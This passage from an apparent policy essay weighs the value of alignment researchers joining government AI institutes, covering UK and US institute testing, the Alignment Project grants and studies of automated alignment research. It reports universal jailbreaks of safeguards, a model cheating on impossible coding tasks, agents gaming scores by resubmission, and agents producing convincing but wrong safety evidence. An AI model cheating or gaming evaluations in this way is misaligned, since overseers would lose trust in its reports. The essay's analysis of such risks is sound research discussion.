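The work on safeguards had a more direct effect. In every round of testing, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past the safeguards for many different forbidden requests. It often developed them in just hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak the institute had reported by launch, though the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

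OpenAI would have had some outside findings even without the UK institute. Apollo Research tested the same model for deception and sabotage, Irregular tested its hacking abilities, SecureBio tested its knowledge of biology, and four private teams attacked its safeguards. The institute's contribution is clearest on safeguards. OpenAI had also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, and the institute still found ones that worked. So c is probably well above zero for the institute staff who tested the safeguards, although the card doesn't show whether the private teams found the same weaknesses.

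The evidence on Anthropic is more mixed. According to Transformer, the system card for Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the US institute. But Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* that US researchers tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is reporting praise for its own product, and the passage gives no test results. The passage does show that the US institute was still doing relevant work that the system cards don't mention.

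### Authority, money and staff

Neither institute can make a company do anything, so legal authority can't explain the difference. But the UK institute seems to have had more influence inside its own government, partly because Jade Leung was then also advising the prime minister.

The US institute had no comparable position, and its evaluations had little effect on the decision to block Anthropic's models. According to Transformer, the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff afterwards pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access.

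Money and staff explain part of the difference. The UK institute has several times as much of both as the US institute, which helps it study alignment and monitorability as well as hacking. But resources don't explain why the US institute appeared in OpenAI's card in April and not in July, since its budget had not changed.

The halt to the institute's published assessments came between the two cards, so its freedom to share findings had changed. That change is the most likely reason for the missing sections, though this is an inference. The institute may have tested GPT-5.6 and shared its findings privately, or it may not have tested the model with OpenAI at all.

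So a larger budget alone probably wouldn't close the gap. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million a year the US institute could do similar work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, such as the Department of Energy, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The move might give its staff better equipment, but it wouldn't oblige the White House to listen to them.

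In this calculation, c counts additional work whether or not anyone uses it. If decision-makers ignore half of what the 20 advisers produce, the useful gain is 4.5 policy staff instead of 9. Before accepting a post, a researcher could ask the agency to name a recent decision that its technical findings changed. If it can't, her work will probably have little influence.

### Grants that enlarge outside research

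The calculation leaves out that a government researcher can also increase the amount of research other people do. The best example so far is the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's grant programme, which began in July 2025 with £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026. The institute had made smaller grants before, including 20 for systemic AI safety in April 2025, according to a list of its announcements.

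UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute chose the first projects. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability, and chose 101 for full applications. They then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final selection. The 60 winning projects came from eight countries, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

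The Alignment Project's £27 million is a lot of money for the field. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of technical alignment and oversight projects, spent about $12 million on them in 2024. The £27 million is worth about three times as much, although it may be spread over several years.

If a researcher-year costs roughly £150,000, including computing and overheads, the programme's £27 million would pay for about 180 researcher-years. Some of the money would have reached alignment research anyway, because the backers include Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and other organisations that might have funded it directly. Some recipients would also have done similar work without the grant. If only a quarter of the research is additional, the programme still adds 45 researcher-years. By comparison, in the middle case of the calculation, the field loses about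 17 researcher-years over two years by having 20 people in advisory posts.

The choice of projects supports the idea that some of this work is new. Two recipients, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, study how rules and incentives affect behaviour and are applying their methods to AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on making the results of AI training more predictable. Such grants bring new people into the field, which could eventually raise r as well. A grant to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety nonprofit, is less likely to do so, because LawZero was already working on the problem.

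Running the programme well required alignment researchers. They had to judge 800 proposals from fields as different as economics and learning theory, and the institute's alignment team also offers funding recipients a researcher to discuss ideas with. Officials without knowledge of alignment research could have distributed the same money, but they would probably have chosen worse projects.

The Alignment Project may not last. In February the AI Security Institute promised that applications for another round would open in the summer. By August it considered a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely" and gave no reason, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The departures from its alignment team may have contributed, since a small team that loses its leaders has less time to assess proposals. The project is a good reason to join a team like this one, but it is a poor argument for moving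 into government in general, because most government posts don't come with grant money.

### What automated researchers can already replace

The calculation assumes that only people do alignment research. If AI systems can do much of it, losing a human researcher may matter less. The best evidence that they can is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which tested whether AI agents could train bad behaviour out of language models. Two of the three authors worked at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing what its models can do.

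The experiment covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already know how to measure, such as deception, obeying disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, in which a model gives up a true answer to agree with the user. For each behaviour, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open-weight model. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score. It repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

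The score is the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed. If the original model behaves well in 60% of cases and the trained model in 80%, the method has closed half of the gap. Each agent's method had to improve the model on three to five benchmarks at once, and it scored zero if it failed on even one. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They also hid one benchmark from the agents to check that the model's behaviour had really changed.

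For all ten behaviours, the best-scoring method also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements mostly persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The team also asked 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety to propose methods for seven of the behaviours. Each had published on at least one of the ten behaviours and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. A full 48-hour run by five agents would cost about $960, not counting the processors, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

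This result is weaker evidence against the human researchers than it appears, because they submitted an idea and never saw its score, while the agents could learn from about 150 attempts. Having so many attempts also makes a lucky high score likely. The best of 150 equally good methods would typically score more than 2.5 standard deviations of measurement noise above their average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that the 28 participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers.

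Another result looks worse for human researchers. In 30 runs, the team gave the agents a human idea to start from, and these runs did no better than 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction. But all the agents had first read a survey of earlier research, most of it presumably by humans. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on the same published approach. When the team removed the survey from one run, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap, down from 29.4%, though a single run proves little. Agents that rely so heavily on the literature may do worse on problems that nobody has written about.

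In a further experiment that was closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on a test of the ten behaviours, while the released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples. Neither score measures other dangerous behaviours, which may matter more.

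### What still needs human judgement

The best reply to the study is in a paper that appeared three months earlier. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong evidence that a model is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone. All four authors, including Irving, then worked at the UK institute.

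The argument concerns tasks that have no clear measure of success and that people judge badly. One is inferring from a test result how a model will behave in real use. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence for this, because nobody can safely give a dangerous model the chance to cause a disaster. Another is combining many pieces of evidence. Ten studies that share a mistaken assumption may all agree, and a reviewer who treats them as independent will be far too confident.

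People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to catch. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones the judges miss. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. In most sciences, later work corrects such errors, but the correction may come too late if a company releases a dangerous model because of one.

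The argument is theoretical, and the authors don't measure how often agents would make such errors in alignment research, but some evidence supports it. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 2.4% of their agents' 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. Chen and colleagues think that an agent that tried harder to win could manipulate the evaluation itself, and they accept that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise.

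The two papers are therefore compatible. Agents can now do much of the work of finding fixes for problems that already have good tests. People still have to notice new problems, design the tests and decide what the results mean.

This can make human researchers more important. Suppose a researcher spends half of her time developing fixes and half judging whether tests are reliable. Once agents develop the fixes, she can spend all of her time on the tests. If she then leaves for an advisory post, her absence matters less for developing fixes, but her group loses a full year of work on the tests for every year she is away, twice as much as before.

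The loss to research when someone moves into government therefore depends increasingly on what that researcher does. Those who mainly improve scores on established benchmarks will become easier to replace, while experienced evaluators, whom governments most want to hire, will probably become harder to replace.

### Which expertise is scarcer

Michael Kratsios has complained that model testers are hard to recruit, and Jay Obernolte has worked to enlarge the US institute. Both positions reflect the view that government lacks technical expertise. According to FedScoop, Obernolte cited the attack on Hugging Face as proof that the institute's work was urgent. An October commentary from Federal News Network, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), calls for the government to rebuild its expertise immediately.

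The 2025 count found almost as many non-technical staff as technical ones, so the size of the field doesn't show that policy specialists in general are scarcer. The argument for scarcity is stronger for people who can both find the flaw in a company's safety test and explain it to a minister, since there may be very few of them.

One objection is that governments often already have the expertise they need. According to Transformer, the US institute is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but the administration still made its main decisions about Anthropic's models largely without it. Another expert there might have changed nothing. The objection is weaker in Brussels, where the European AI Office has strong legal powers but too few specialists to use them fully.

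Others stress the shortage of research. When the UK institute launched the Alignment Project, Irving warned that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development". He was announcing a research fund, so he had a reason to stress the need for it, but his later paper with Bowkis gives independent grounds to think that experienced researchers are scarce. If people have to judge what AI agents produce, and the agents produce more every month, progress will be limited by the number of people who can judge it well.

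Irving's career is the best reply to the objection that research loses when alignment researchers move into government. He wrote alignment papers while working for the government and helped direct money to dozens of outside projects, so it is hard to argue that research as a whole lost by his move. But few researchers will have his freedom or a grant programme to run, so his case is weak evidence about someone who joins a legislator's office.

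Neither pay nor hiring times settle the dispute. AI companies pay leading researchers far more than governments do, but they pay for what is profitable, which may differ from what is valuable to the public. The European AI Office's long hiring delays may reflect a shortage of candidates or just a slow procedure. It would be more useful to compare what happens when similar posts stay empty. If an agency without an evaluator accepts a weak safety case, and a research group with a similar vacancy finishes a paper three months late, the agency needs the researcher more.

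Current evidence suggests that experienced evaluators are scarcer than either policy staff or researchers in general. An evaluator probably adds most in an agency that has access to models and can act on or publish her findings, and least in an advisory post where her superiors have already decided.

### When both sides hire from one small group

Moves into government can also tie testers to companies and make the two more alike. This adds to Christoph's concern about the shortage of independent evaluators and Tim Stretton's concern about the interests of those who fund congressional fellows.

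Money creates similar ties. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, while the UK institute was testing OpenAI's models. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the programme. There is no sign that this changed any test result. But the institute would face an awkward choice if it had a damaging report on OpenAI to publish shortly before asking the company for more money.

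People can also make the same mistakes without any conflict of interest. Suppose a company's reviewer and the government's reviewer each miss one serious flaw in five. If they work independently, both will miss 4% of the flaws. If they trained in the same group and always overlook the same things, both will miss 20%, and the government's review adds nothing. If they overlook the same things half of the time and miss flaws independently otherwise, both will miss 12%.

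Defenders of the current practice can answer that the alternative is worse. A reviewer with no ties to the field may miss half of the flaws. Together, she and the company's reviewer would let 10% through even if they worked entirely independently, which is only slightly better than the 12% for two experts who share half of their blind spots. Rules on shareholding, disclosure and recusal also deal with many of the financial conflicts, although not with shared habits of thought.

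A government can get some of the benefits of both technical knowledge and an outside view by hiring people from other fields to work with former alignment researchers. The team could include a statistician, a measurement specialist and someone who has investigated aviation or nuclear accidents. These hires would need a few months to learn how language models work, but they would be more likely to question assumptions that everyone in alignment research shares. Hiring them would also take fewer experienced people away from that research.
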